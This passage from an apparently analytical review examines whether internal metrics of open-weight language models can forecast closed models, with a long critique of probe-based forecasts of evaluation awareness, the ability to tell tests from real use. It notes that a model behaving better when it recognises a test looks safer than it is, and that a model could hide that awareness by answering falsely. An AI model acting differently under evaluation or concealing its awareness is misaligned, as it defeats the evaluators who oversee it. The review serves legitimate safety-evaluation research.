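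Baek and Tegmark then measured how neatly each model arranges related words. In a neat arrangement, the step from "man" to "woman" is nearly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". At 1.5 billion parameters, the original model's arrangement was generally neater, but at 14 billion the distilled model's was neater for every type of relation tested. A forecaster who used the small model's result to correct this metric for distillation would therefore adjust the large model's score in the wrong direction.

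The change of sign may not be due to size alone. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) lists a Qwen model specialised in mathematics as the starting point for the 7-billion-parameter student and a general Qwen model for the 14-billion-parameter student. With so few pairs, the effects of size and starting model are hard to separate.

### Probes can survive distillation

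The best evidence that distillation doesn't necessarily ruin internal metrics comes from Tsatsos, who fitted linear probes to four base models (7 to 32 billion parameters) to tell harmful requests from harmless ones that use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to a version of the same base model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and to the developer's own chat version.

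Across both kinds of successor, the direction separating harmful from harmless requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet the probes' AUC, the chance of ranking a random harmful request above a random harmless one, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the original test, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a separate set of prompts. A probe reads activations along a single direction, so movement at right angles to it doesn't affect the score.

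*Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) reports similar stability in much smaller students. Probe scores for six broad concepts, such as whether a text is in French or contains code, changed by an average of 1.27 percentage points, and every concept stayed readable even in a student compressed 81-fold.

A probe that works equally well before and after distillation can still give an unreliable forecast. DeepSeek's distilled models reason far better than the base models they started from, so a property that was equally readable in both would give the same metric value at two very different levels of capability. Similarly, the 81-fold compressed student keeps its broad concepts even though the paper finds a minimum error that narrow students can't get below.

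Tsatsos found that distillation changed a model's activations more than reinforcement learning did. After distillation, a prompt's activations had a cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.96 with the base model's, where 1 means the same direction. In a preliminary run on checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning, the similarity was at least 0.9998. Beren could therefore be right that reinforcement learning supplies most of the capability, even if distillation causes most of the internal change. That inference may not hold for frontier laboratories, which use far more reinforcement learning than those checkpoints received.

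### How many independent models a pool contains

Models that share a base model, a teacher or synthetic data tend to fall on the same side of a fitted curve. If one Qwen model has an unusually high probe score for its capability, other Qwen models probably do too. Treating related models as independent observations makes a forecast look more precise than it is.

Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people from one household, and their correction needs only three quantities. Let n be the number of models, m the number in each family, and r the correlation between the errors of two models in the same family. If each error has variance σ², the errors of m unrelated models add up to a total with variance mσ². Correlation adds rσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, which multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r. The effective sample size is therefore

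n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

For twelve models in three families of four with r = 0.6, this gives an effective sample size of 12 / 2.8, or about 4.3 independent models. The standard error of an average is therefore 1.7 times what a forecaster would calculate by treating all twelve as independent. An estimated slope against model size may lose less precision, because comparing models within a family removes the effect of whatever they have in common.

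*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (Hirsch, Raab and colleagues, 2026) applied the correction to five open models chosen partly for their technical diversity. The models judged which of 65,295 Linux packages involve cryptography. Their judgments had a correlation of about 0.52, which made the five models equivalent to roughly 1.6 independent ones. Some of this agreement must come from the models being right about the same packages, so 0.52 is not an estimate of r for an internal metric. But it does suggest that different model names are poor evidence of independence.

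Linguists have a similar difficulty with related languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) examines whether the way a language attaches affixes correlates with its use of prepositions or postpositions. When the analysis separated language families from individual languages, the language-level correlation was 0.50 with a credible interval from −0.67 to 0.98, so many languages had provided very little independent evidence.

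Applying the formula to AI models requires deciding what counts as a family. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on text generated by R1. Grouping models by developer would separate it from Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations it still largely shares. Tsatsos cites earlier work in which an internal warning signal for planted misbehaviour transferred between models with the same base but not between models with different bases. For probes, the base model may therefore be the more important ancestor.

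The usual correction is too small when models in different families share a teacher, because the formula treats those models as unrelated. The US agencies' lists suggest that families do share teachers, since some version of Claude is listed as a source for all six companies, and GPT-5 for DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Beren says that Chinese laboratories also distil from one another, and Lambert notes that strong open-weight models can now replace closed ones as teachers.

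If s is the correlation between models in different families, the formula becomes

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r + (n − m)s).

The table uses r = 0.6 and an invented but modest s of 0.2.

| Pool | Number of models | n_eff, families unrelated | n_eff, shared teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 families of 4 | 12 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| 3 families of 20 | 60 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| 15 families of 4 | 60 | 21.4 | 4.3 |

Adding models to the same three families barely raises n_eff, whether or not the families share a teacher. Adding new families raises it a lot if they are unrelated, but if they share a teacher, n_eff cannot exceed 1/s, which is 5 here, no matter how many families the forecaster adds.

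A forecaster can estimate r from the pool by checking whether errors are more alike within families than between them, but can't estimate s from it if every family learned from the same teacher. The teacher's influence would then shift all the models together without changing the scatter around the curve, so the forecaster could detect the shift only by using models that didn't learn from that teacher.

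## A forecast of evaluation awareness from open models, examined

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposed a power-law forecast of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Evaluators want such a forecast because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Other researchers have since repeated parts of the work with different models and prompts. Their results help to show which of the forecast's weaknesses come from studying only open models and which from the measurement itself.

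### From activations to a point on the plot

The method comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who had used it on one Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Chaudhary and colleagues applied it to each of their models in four steps:

1. They ran 203 short questions through the model, each in one version that suggests a test and one that suggests ordinary use. One question asks whether the model is aware of undergoing an evaluation and offers "Yes" and "No" as answers.
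2. At every layer, they averaged the activations for each version and subtracted the deployment average from the test average. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction v, which serves as that layer's probe.
3. They ran 400 other prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), half of them labelled as tests and half as deployment. For each prompt they measured how far the activations pointed along v and averaged the result over the tokens.
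4. They computed the AUROC of these scores at every layer and plotted the result for the best layer.

AUROC, the same measure as the AUC of the harmful-request probes, is the chance that a random test prompt scores higher than a random deployment prompt. If two test prompts score 3 and 1 and two deployment prompts score 2 and 0, the test prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The AUROC is 1 if the probe ranks every pair correctly, 0 if it ranks every pair backwards, and 0.5 on average if the scores are random.

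The vertical axis of the plot shows the distance from chance,

D = |AUROC − 0.5|,

so an AUROC of 0.75 and one of 0.25 both count as 0.25. There is a reason for ignoring the sign. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) used the same method and points out that the direction comes from the token that carries the answer, while the scores average over all the tokens in a prompt. A high score therefore need not mean "more like a test". But if the sign has no fixed meaning, D shows only that the two sets of prompts differ along some direction. It doesn't show that the model represents one set as tests.

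Reporting only the best layer also makes the signal look more consistent than it is. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 36 variants of open-weight models. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 chat model, the best layer had an AUROC of 0.81, but the average over all layers was 0.51. In 12 of the 36 variants, the average was below 0.5, so at least some layers ranked the prompts backwards. The best layer's score may also be partly luck, because the researcher picks the layer using the same prompts used to score it.

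### Ten models in the main fit

The abstract of the 2025 paper reports 15 models in four families, but its reproducibility statement appears to list only ten from those families: five Gemma-3 models, two Phi-3, two Llama-3.1 and GPT-OSS-20B. The other five are probably the Qwen models that Chaudhary and colleagues left out of the main analysis. If errors within a family have a correlation of 0.6, as in the earlier illustration, these ten models are about as useful for estimating an average as four independent ones.

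A family with one or two sizes can't show whether it follows a power law, because a power law can pass exactly through any two points. Only Gemma-3 has more than two sizes, and Chaudhary and colleagues describe its largest model, with 27 billion parameters, as an outlier from the family's trend. The evidence for the shape of the curve within a family therefore comes from four Gemma models, none above 12 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-70B is the only model above 27 billion, so the upper end of the curve depends heavily on a single point. The text gives no exponent, no measure of fit and no prediction for a model kept out of the fit.

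The missing Qwen models matter more than you would expect from their number. Chaudhary and colleagues report that small Qwen models had unusually strong signals, concentrated in different layers than in other families, and, in the appendix, that the signal did not grow with size as expected. The metric is the outcome in a trend forecast, so leaving out a family because its metric behaves differently is selection on the outcome.

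Suppose D rises by 0.1 for every tenfold increase in size in half of all model families and stays flat in the other half. A researcher who drops the flat families as anomalous will find a consistent rise of 0.1 in the rest and may forecast the same for a closed family. But the average rise across all families is 0.05, and half of all closed families would show none. The researcher can't detect the mistake from the remaining data, because the families that don't fit the trend have been dropped. For the same reason, agreement among the four remaining families is weak evidence that the trend holds in general.

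Contamination could justify leaving Qwen out. If its training data included the test prompts, a probe might detect that the model had seen them before rather than that it recognised a test. Chaudhary and colleagues cite earlier reports of benchmark contamination in Qwen models, and they still published the Qwen results. But Manek notes that those reports concerned mathematics benchmarks, not SAD. The exclusion rule also looks unevenly applied. Gemma-3-27B peaked at layer 3 and Qwen-2.5-32B at layer 2, and Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that these early peaks may share a cause, yet they kept Gemma.

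Manek looked for contamination in SAD directly, using 11 models from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 families. In one test, each model was given the first 60% of a question and tried to complete it. Scores for overlap with the real ending ranged from 0.11 to 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match, and did not distinguish Qwen from the other families. In another test, Manek compared how well each model predicted the test questions and a matched set from the same dataset. Every model predicted the test questions less well, the opposite of what memorisation would produce.

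Those results count against simple memorisation but aren't conclusive. The matched set shares some question text with the test set, and most of the Qwen models showed a smaller difference between the two sets than the other families did. Qwen's training data could also have contained a lot of general discussion of AI testing, which neither check would detect. A researcher concerned about this could report the fit with and without Qwen, and the forecast would then have to allow for both fits.

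### Why the power law must eventually fail

A power law for the signal has the form D = cN^b, where N is the number of parameters. If the signal grows with N, b is positive and the power law has no upper limit, but D cannot exceed 0.5 because AUROC cannot exceed 1.

Suppose, with invented values, that D is 0.15 at 1 billion parameters and 0.30 at 70 billion. The exponent is then b = ln 2 / ln 70 ≈ 0.163, and the curve reaches 0.5 at about 1.6 trillion parameters. For a model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, it predicts D = 0.55, which would mean an AUROC of 1.05, above the maximum of 1. With a smaller positive exponent, the curve would still pass 0.5, but at a larger size.

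The forecast becomes inaccurate before it reaches impossible values, because the true curve has to flatten before the ceiling. Ten models of at most 70 billion parameters give little information about where the flattening starts. The practical ceiling may also be lower than 0.5 if some prompts are ambiguous or mislabeled.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, avoid the problem by modelling the error, E = 1 − AUROC, with a power law that falls towards zero:

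E = A × N^(−α).

They trained probes on 20 base models from five families, using up to a million labelled examples for each of six tasks, such as telling true statements from false ones. For the true-or-false task in Qwen2.5, with N in billions, they found A = 0.15 and α = 0.22. Each doubling of model size cut the error by about 14%, and it fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion. Extending the curve to 2.8 trillion parameters gives an AUROC of about 0.97, which may be wrong but is possible.

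Changing the formula doesn't make one curve fit every model family. On the same task, a tenfold increase in size would cut the error by about 60% in Qwen3.5 but by about 21% in Ministral-3.

These results also weaken the case for treating Qwen as a special problem for probes. All seven Qwen2.5 models lay within 0.012 of the fitted curve. They were base models without chat training, and none of the tasks concerned evaluation awareness, so Qwen could still be unusual in the setting that Chaudhary and colleagues studied. But Qwen's failure to follow their trend could equally mean that their measurement is less stable.

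The horizontal axis shows total parameters, and Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters at a time. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model with about 3.6 billion active parameters. The plot places it at 20 billion, but plotting active parameters would move it to the left of all the Gemma models above 1 billion.

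### Trends within families

Manek measured more sizes per family with the same 203 pairs and the same 400 prompts. The first three rows of the table give Manek's results. The other rows come from Nayan and colleagues, who used a subset of the prompts.

| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | AUROC at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.71, 0.79, 0.79, 0.69, 0.75, 0.73 |
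| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 0.76, 0.66, 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | 0.87, 0.69 |
| Gemma 2, chat versions | 2, 9 | 0.69, 0.71 |
| Gemma 3, chat versions | 1, 4, 12 | 0.68, 0.76, 0.81 |
| Gemma 3, base versions | 1, 4, 12 | 0.76, 0.77, 0.70 |
| Qwen3, reasoning mode off | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 | 0.72, 0.75, 0.75, 0.73, 0.68 |

An AUROC of 0.75 from 200 test and 200 deployment prompts has a standard error of about 0.024 by the usual formula. Some of the ups and downs in Qwen 2.5 could be noise, but Gemma 2's fall from 0.76 to 0.59 is too large to be noise. Manek's results show that the rise is not a general property of open models, but they don't refute the original measurements, because none of the 11 models was among the ten in the main fit.

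The chat versions of Gemma 3 are the exception, with a steady rise that the base versions don't show. The Gemma 3 family supplied five of the ten models in the 2025 fit, so Chaudhary and colleagues may well have mistaken a real pattern in Gemma 3 for a general one.

The two later studies also disagree with each other. Between 2 and 9 billion parameters, the Gemma 2 signal falls in Manek's data but rises in Nayan and colleagues' data. The two studies' results for the Llama 3.2 chat models agree closely. If changing the prompts can reverse a trend between two model sizes, a forecaster needs results from several sets of prompts before extrapolating any trend.

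Manek also compared the internal signal with behaviour by asking the 11 models directly whether each prompt came from a test. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 had the strongest internal signal, yet it was right only 51% of the time and gave a usable answer for only 60% of the prompts. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was right 77% of the time despite a weaker internal signal.

Nayan and colleagues compared a broader set of 37 open-weight models from seven families, counting the two modes of each Qwen3 model separately. In their main behavioural test, models classified 500 chat transcripts. AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size, while chat training added 0.05 to 0.17 within a family. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people.

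Nayan and colleagues then compared six measures that researchers might all call evaluation awareness. Only one of the 15 pairs was significantly correlated. Models that were better at classifying transcripts changed their answers to harmful requests less when the wording suggested a hypothetical or real situation (rank correlation −0.79, barely changed after controlling for size). The correlation between skill at classifying transcripts and the probe signal was −0.11, not distinguishable from zero. They conclude that there are at least three loosely connected traits: an internal signal, a behavioural skill that depends largely on format, and how easily rewording changes that skill. A curve for the internal signal therefore forecasts only one of these traits, which isn't the one that evaluators worry about most.

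### Recognising a test or its layout

Test prompts often look different from ordinary requests. For instance, they may offer four lettered answers, so a probe could succeed by detecting the layout. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated layout from purpose in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using benchmark questions, real user requests, similar requests rewritten as benchmark questions, and opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, which look like ordinary conversation.

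Devbunova trained one probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests of similar length. A second probe was also trained on the other two kinds of prompt, so layout no longer indicated whether a prompt was a test. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

| Prompt | Usual training | Training with layout balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question | 98.8% | 98.5% |
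| User request | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User request rewritten as a benchmark question | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening line from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The first probe had learned to detect the layout of prompts almost perfectly but could hardly detect their purpose. Rewriting user requests in a formal, academic tone had almost no effect on the probe, so it was responding to the prompts' structure rather than their style.

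The second probe's success is harder to interpret. Its training and test prompts came from the same four sources, so it could have learned to recognise lines from dialogue benchmarks rather than tests in general. Those lines may also be poor examples of recognisable tests, because an ordinary opening remark need not contain any sign that it comes from a benchmark.

Devbunova fitted probes to benchmark questions, whereas Chaudhary and colleagues built theirs from 203 question pairs, so the 94.5% doesn't carry over directly. There is other evidence that words and layout affect the kind of probe Chaudhary and colleagues used. In Manek's 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe worked best on the first of 48 layers. Manek recorded activations before each layer's attention step, so the first layer's activations apparently did not yet combine information from different words. Manek suggests that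 larger models may represent the test context more abstractly and therefore earlier, but a signal in the first layer could depend only on which words a prompt contains.

However, Nayan and colleagues took probes built from the question pairs and tested them on Devbunova's four kinds of prompt, and still found AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.75 at the best layer in ten Gemma models. So some signal remains when layout and purpose vary separately. They also added instructions to the SAD prompts, such as a request for a particular output format, and found that average AUROC changed by 0.02 or less. This is weaker evidence, because adding the same text to every prompt preserves the original differences between them.

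How a researcher fits the probe can matter more than the size of the model. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model, the direction from the question pairs had an AUROC of 0.71 on the SAD prompts. A probe that Nayan and colleagues fitted to some of the SAD prompts reached 0.996 on the rest. D was therefore 0.21 with the first method and almost at its maximum with the second. The first method measures how well a direction transfers from one set of prompts to another, so D could rise with model size because transfer improves, rather than because larger models hold more information about being tested.

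Formatting also affected the original measurements. Input to chat models is normally formatted with a template, a set of markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Chaudhary and colleagues tried three templates on GPT-OSS-20B, and the default one from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, gave a much higher peak than the other two. They reasonably preferred the default, since a template that wasn't used in training could hide a real signal. But GPT-OSS-20B was the only member of its family in the fit, so the choice of template determined how high that family appeared on the plot.

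### Closed models judged by their answers

Outsiders can still ask a closed model whether a transcript looks like a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight closed and four open models, using 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions about where the transcript came from, and the score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation.

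| Models | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, then Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | 0.76, then 0.88 and 0.89 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76, 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) | 0.78 to 0.81 |

The newest model in each closed family did best, which fits the idea that more capable models recognise tests more easily. This result doesn't confirm a power law in size, because newer models also differ in training and closed developers don't publish parameter counts. The Claude comparison also mixes progress over time with the difference between a small model and larger ones.

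The four open models did about as well as the older closed ones and worse than the newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models, though they were released within about four months of those newest models. A forecast from these open models alone would have been somewhat too low for the newest closed ones. The gap between the best open and best closed model is 0.08, which is small enough for the choice of questions to matter. Li and colleagues chose questions separately for each model because a fixed set lowered some scores by up to 0.08.

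Their results also depended on which model had written the replies in the real-use transcripts. This accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores on those transcripts, and every judge rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. Correcting for this raised the AUROC of six closed models by 0.03 to 0.07. The correction requires transcripts from the judge's own model family, which were not available for the open models, so the table gives uncorrected figures for all twelve.

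An output test can't check the probe forecast directly because it prompts the model to look for signs of a test, whereas the probe measures a signal that may be present without such a prompt. Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted, if it answers honestly. But a model could hide its awareness by giving false answers. For a closed model, only the developer can then examine the internals, and some developers have done so.

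Models' unprompted writing is no better a substitute. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. A probe separated test prompts from ordinary ones in all six, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts contained no sign that it suspected a test. The rank correlation between a prompt's probe score and signs of awareness in the response was below 0.19 in absolute value at every layer, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well.

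### What access to closed models would change

If the developers of closed models let outside researchers run these probes, the researchers could check whether those models lie on the curve. They would also need the parameter counts to know where on the curve to look. Even if the curve is correct, it gives no forecast for a particular closed model whose size is secret.

Access would also help with differences in post-training. Heidari and colleagues followed two Olmo 3 models through successive stages of training and found that the probe signal was already present in the base models. It became much stronger after fine-tuning on example responses, although the number of parameters stayed the same. Nayan and colleagues found that the AUROC of chat versions ranged from 0.08 below to 0.12 above that of their base versions. Across Manek's Qwen 2.5 models, which differ 64-fold in size, AUROC varied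 by only 0.10. A closed developer's post-training could therefore move a model above or below the curve by as much as a large change in size would.

Access to closed models would not fix the ceiling on D, the choice of the best layer or a probe that responds to layout. It could make the ceiling a bigger problem, because if frontier models have the strongest signals, their D values will be closest to 0.5, where D distinguishes models least. More data would not help either if researchers kept leaving out families that break the trend, since they could dismiss a closed family with an unusual curve as easily as they dismissed Qwen.

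Wu and Wei measured more carefully. The two examples in each of their pairs share all their text except the part that decides the label, which largely prevents a probe from succeeding by detecting layout. They fitted curves to at least three of the smallest models in a family and predicted the error for the next larger model. The prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. For Qwen2.5, the number of predictions within 0.02 rose from 7 of 12 with three models in the fit to 10 of 12 with six.

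Nobody has shown that evaluation awareness would scale as smoothly under the same conditions. If it does, a closed model's developers are best placed to forecast it, because they may have several smaller models built with the same recipe. Outsiders would need internal access to those smaller models as well as to the flagship, because even among the open models, one family's slope predicted another's poorly.

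## Whether capable models converge on the same representations

One argument, if it is correct, would make most problems with open-only samples unimportant. If all capable models end up with much the same internals, it matters little whose models a forecaster measures. The argument has three premises:

1. As models become more capable, their representations become more alike.
2. Closed frontier models follow the same trend.
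3. When models have similar representations, an internal metric has the same relation to capability in all of them.

If all three premises hold, open and closed models with the same metric value have the same expected capability, as an unbiased forecast requires. Each needs its own evidence, because any one could be true while the others are false.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed that capable models converge on the same representations. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. Photographs and sentences are like those shadows because both are partial records of one world. According to the hypothesis, a model that learns enough from either will arrive at the same statistical picture of that world.

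Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why models might converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves a model with fewer options. If one representation is best, larger models are more likely to reach it. Neural networks also tend to settle on simple solutions, which narrows the options further. None of these reasons depends on whether a developer publishes the weights, so the hypothesis could support forecasts of closed models.

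Huh and colleagues tested 78 vision models and found that those able to solve more tasks had more similar representations. Language models that predicted text better also had representations more similar to those of vision models. The researchers acknowledge that pictures and text may each carry information that the other lacks, which could stop the representations of vision and language models from becoming identical.

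### A small example of nearest-neighbour alignment

Much of the evidence comes from comparing lists of nearest neighbours. Suppose two models each process five words, and a researcher looks up every word's two nearest neighbours in each model.

| Word | Neighbours in model A | Neighbours in model B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 2 |
| dog | cat, wolf | cat, wolf | 2 |
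| wolf | dog, cat | dog, cat | 2 |
| car | bus, wolf | bus, cat | 1 |
| bus | car, wolf | car, cat | 1 |

The models share eight of ten neighbours, so their alignment is 0.8, but some of that overlap is expected by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that two unrelated models score k/(n − 1) on average, where k is the number of neighbours and n the number of inputs. That average is 2/4, or 0.5, in this example, and about 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, a common choice.

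By this measure, the similarity between current models is well above chance but far from complete. With Wikipedia captions, Herbst and colleagues found a best match of 0.143 between the language model Qwen3-8B and the vision model DINOv3, or about 1.4 shared neighbours out of ten. With better captions, some pairs of text and vision models exceeded 0.3. Pairs of models for the same kind of data reached about 0.5.

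The score does not measure how far apart items are. If both vehicles were a hundred times further from the animals in model B, every list in the table would stay the same.

### Does similarity grow with capability?

Large models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Gröger and colleagues identify two, width and depth.

Width, the number of values in each activation, mainly affects measures that compare all the inputs at once. The best known is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which equals 1 when two representations match apart from rotation and overall scale. Two unrelated sets of activations made of evenly spread noise of width d would have a CKA of roughly d/(n + d) over n inputs. With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.5 at a width of 1,000 and 0.8 at 4,000. Real activations are less evenly spread, so width inflates their CKA less, but the inflation still favours wide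 models.

Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so a deeper model has more chances of a close match by chance alone. A 24-layer vision model forms 384 layer pairs with a 16-layer language model and 1,920 with an 80-layer one.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the inputs so that captions no longer match their images. They repeat the comparison on the shuffled data, including the search for the best layers, and count only similarity above the level found there. After this correction, the convergence seen in global measures such as CKA largely disappeared, while agreement about nearest neighbours remained. They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are close together but not on the distances between them.

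In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) measured the distance between every pair of sentences in each of 16 open-weight models and calculated the rank correlation between one model's distances and another's. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs but only 0.10 within the smallest neighbourhoods, which contained 0.5% of the sentences. This is compatible with the finding of Gröger and colleagues, who studied how agreement changes with capability, because agreement about close neighbours can be low and still be rising. Low local agreement is a reason for forecasters to be careful with metrics that depend on fine distinctions between similar inputs.

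Agreement also depends on the text. When Wu and Khosla changed the sentences given to one model in each pair, for example from "Nobody is riding the bicycle" to "A person is riding the bicycle", the correlation fell from 0.43 to 0.18. It barely changed when they swapped who did what to whom, as in "The president advised the doctor", which means that much of the agreement on those sentences comes from shared words. When they gave both models lists of invented words, the correlation was still 0.31.

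Language models' representations have some similarity even before training. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones, and a nearest-neighbour measure also scored the untrained models higher. Two random networks given the same text can both preserve similarities already present in it. A high score is therefore weak evidence of shared learning unless scores rise with capability.

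In newer language models, whether representations become more similar as capability rises depends on the captions used in the test. Herbst and colleagues cite earlier work from 2026 in which the trend with capability did not extend to newer models tested on Wikipedia captions. They confirmed that the relation is weak on those captions and found no significant correlation with short, machine-written ones (0.26). With detailed captions written by people, the correlation with MMLU scores was 0.66 and did not change after correcting for width and depth. Cutting those captions to a tenth of their length lowered it only to 0.59, so caption quality seems to matter more than length.

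The trend therefore persists, but the evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests. The 21 models come from six families. If errors within a family had a correlation of 0.6, as in the earlier example, the 21 models would provide about as much evidence as eight independent ones. With eight independent models, a correlation must reach about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. The trend also holds better for some abilities than others. Huh and colleagues reported that mathematics scores rose with alignment in older models, but Herbst and colleagues found no significant relation in newer ones.

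Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, studied what makes two models similar. They took 30 representations from 24 downloadable models and predicted the alignment of all 435 possible pairs from properties such as size, depth, release year and amount of training data. Because many of these properties rise together, they used ridge regression, which keeps the estimated effects small when the data cannot separate them. Alignment was higher when both models had a lot of training data, when both were recent and when both represented text.

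The regression did not include benchmark scores as predictors, so it links alignment to some factors that contribute to capability, not to capability itself. Each representation also appears in 29 pairs, so the 435 results are far from independent. The link with training data should still concern forecasters, because if alignment partly reflects how much data a developer used, two equally capable models with different training recipes may differ in alignment.

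### Do closed models follow the trend?

Measuring alignment requires access to a model's activations. In the studies cited here, every identified language model is one that researchers could run themselves. The largest models had 72 billion parameters in Usama and Chang's study and 4 billion in Bangachev and colleagues' study. Herbst and colleagues could run all their experiments on one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which holds at most 40 billion parameters at the usual precision.

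A few of the measured models, including Google's Gemma and OpenAI's CLIP, come from companies better known for closed systems. This is some evidence that such companies do not build models in an entirely different way. But Google and OpenAI chose to release these models, and both models are small compared with the companies' flagships.

Open models might also converge for reasons specific to them. Usama and Chang cite experiments in which overlap between training datasets and tasks made models more alike. Open developers often use similar public text, and several may have trained their models on outputs from the same closed models. Their models could then grow more similar to one another without approaching a representation that all capable models share.

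Closed models might still resemble the open ones, especially if the open models were trained partly on closed models' outputs. But measuring how similar open models are to each other cannot show whether closed models resemble them. If every pair of open models had a representational alignment of 0.5, a closed model's alignment with each of them could be 0.5 or only 0.2, and the data from the open models would be the same.

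Huh and colleagues give some reason to expect closed models to follow the trend. This expectation is still theoretical, and the 2026 measurements of additional open-weight models did not test it.

### Can similar models differ in capability?

*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three model families trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. Pythia is a transformer, so it can access every earlier token in its input window, while Mamba and RWKV-4 compress earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory. Chen and colleagues hid facts in long passages of unrelated text and asked each model to reproduce one exactly.

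Larger models from different families had more similar representations, with alignment scores reaching above 0.7, compared with 0.01 by chance. But models of about 2.8 billion parameters still differed in how well they retrieved facts from a passage. When the passage contained 16 facts, Pythia retrieved 34.5% of them, Mamba 5% and RWKV-4 none. Across 74 pairs of models, those with more similar representations tended to differ more in retrieval (rank correlation 0.48, or 0.30 after controlling for size).

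The 74 pairs come from only 15 models, so the exact correlation is uncertain, but there was no sign that models with similar representations have similar ability. The result is also narrow because the models have at most 3 billion parameters and because Chen and colleagues chose retrieval expecting the type of memory to determine it.

A gap this large is unlikely between today's leading models. Kimi K3 mixes the two designs: 24 of its 93 layers have access to the whole text, and the other 69 keep a compressed memory. Chen and colleagues list published scores of 84% to 95% for such hybrids on a test of long texts, similar to those of ordinary transformers. Still, the experiment shows that alignment can miss an architectural difference that matters for capability, and outsiders often do not know a closed model's architecture.

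Usama and Chang found another possible difference, between early and late layers. They gave 800 problems to 14 models and split each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the answer would be correct with better-than-chance accuracy. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models read a question in similar ways but produce their answers differently.

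The size of that drop is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. The early figure may also be inflated, since it comes from only 800 problems and activations thousands of values wide, but inflation cannot explain a low figure in the late layers. Herbst and colleagues offer some independent support for a difference between layers. In their comparisons, the final layers never gave the best match and were sometimes far from it.

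The models in Usama and Chang's study were also more alike on problems most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems most got right (0.830), though the order was reversed in mathematics. Similarity between models can therefore reflect shared failure as well as shared ability.

If the best models all had exactly the same representation, any metric calculated from that representation alone would have the same value in each of them. The metric could not explain differences in capability among those models, so a forecast could not rely on it to predict them.

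### Probes and steering directions that transfer

The best evidence for the convergence argument comes from experiments that move a tool from one model to another. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, did this for all 110 ordered pairs of 11 open chat models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each pair, they ran the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fitted a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's. They then passed a direction found in the first model through the map and used it in the second.

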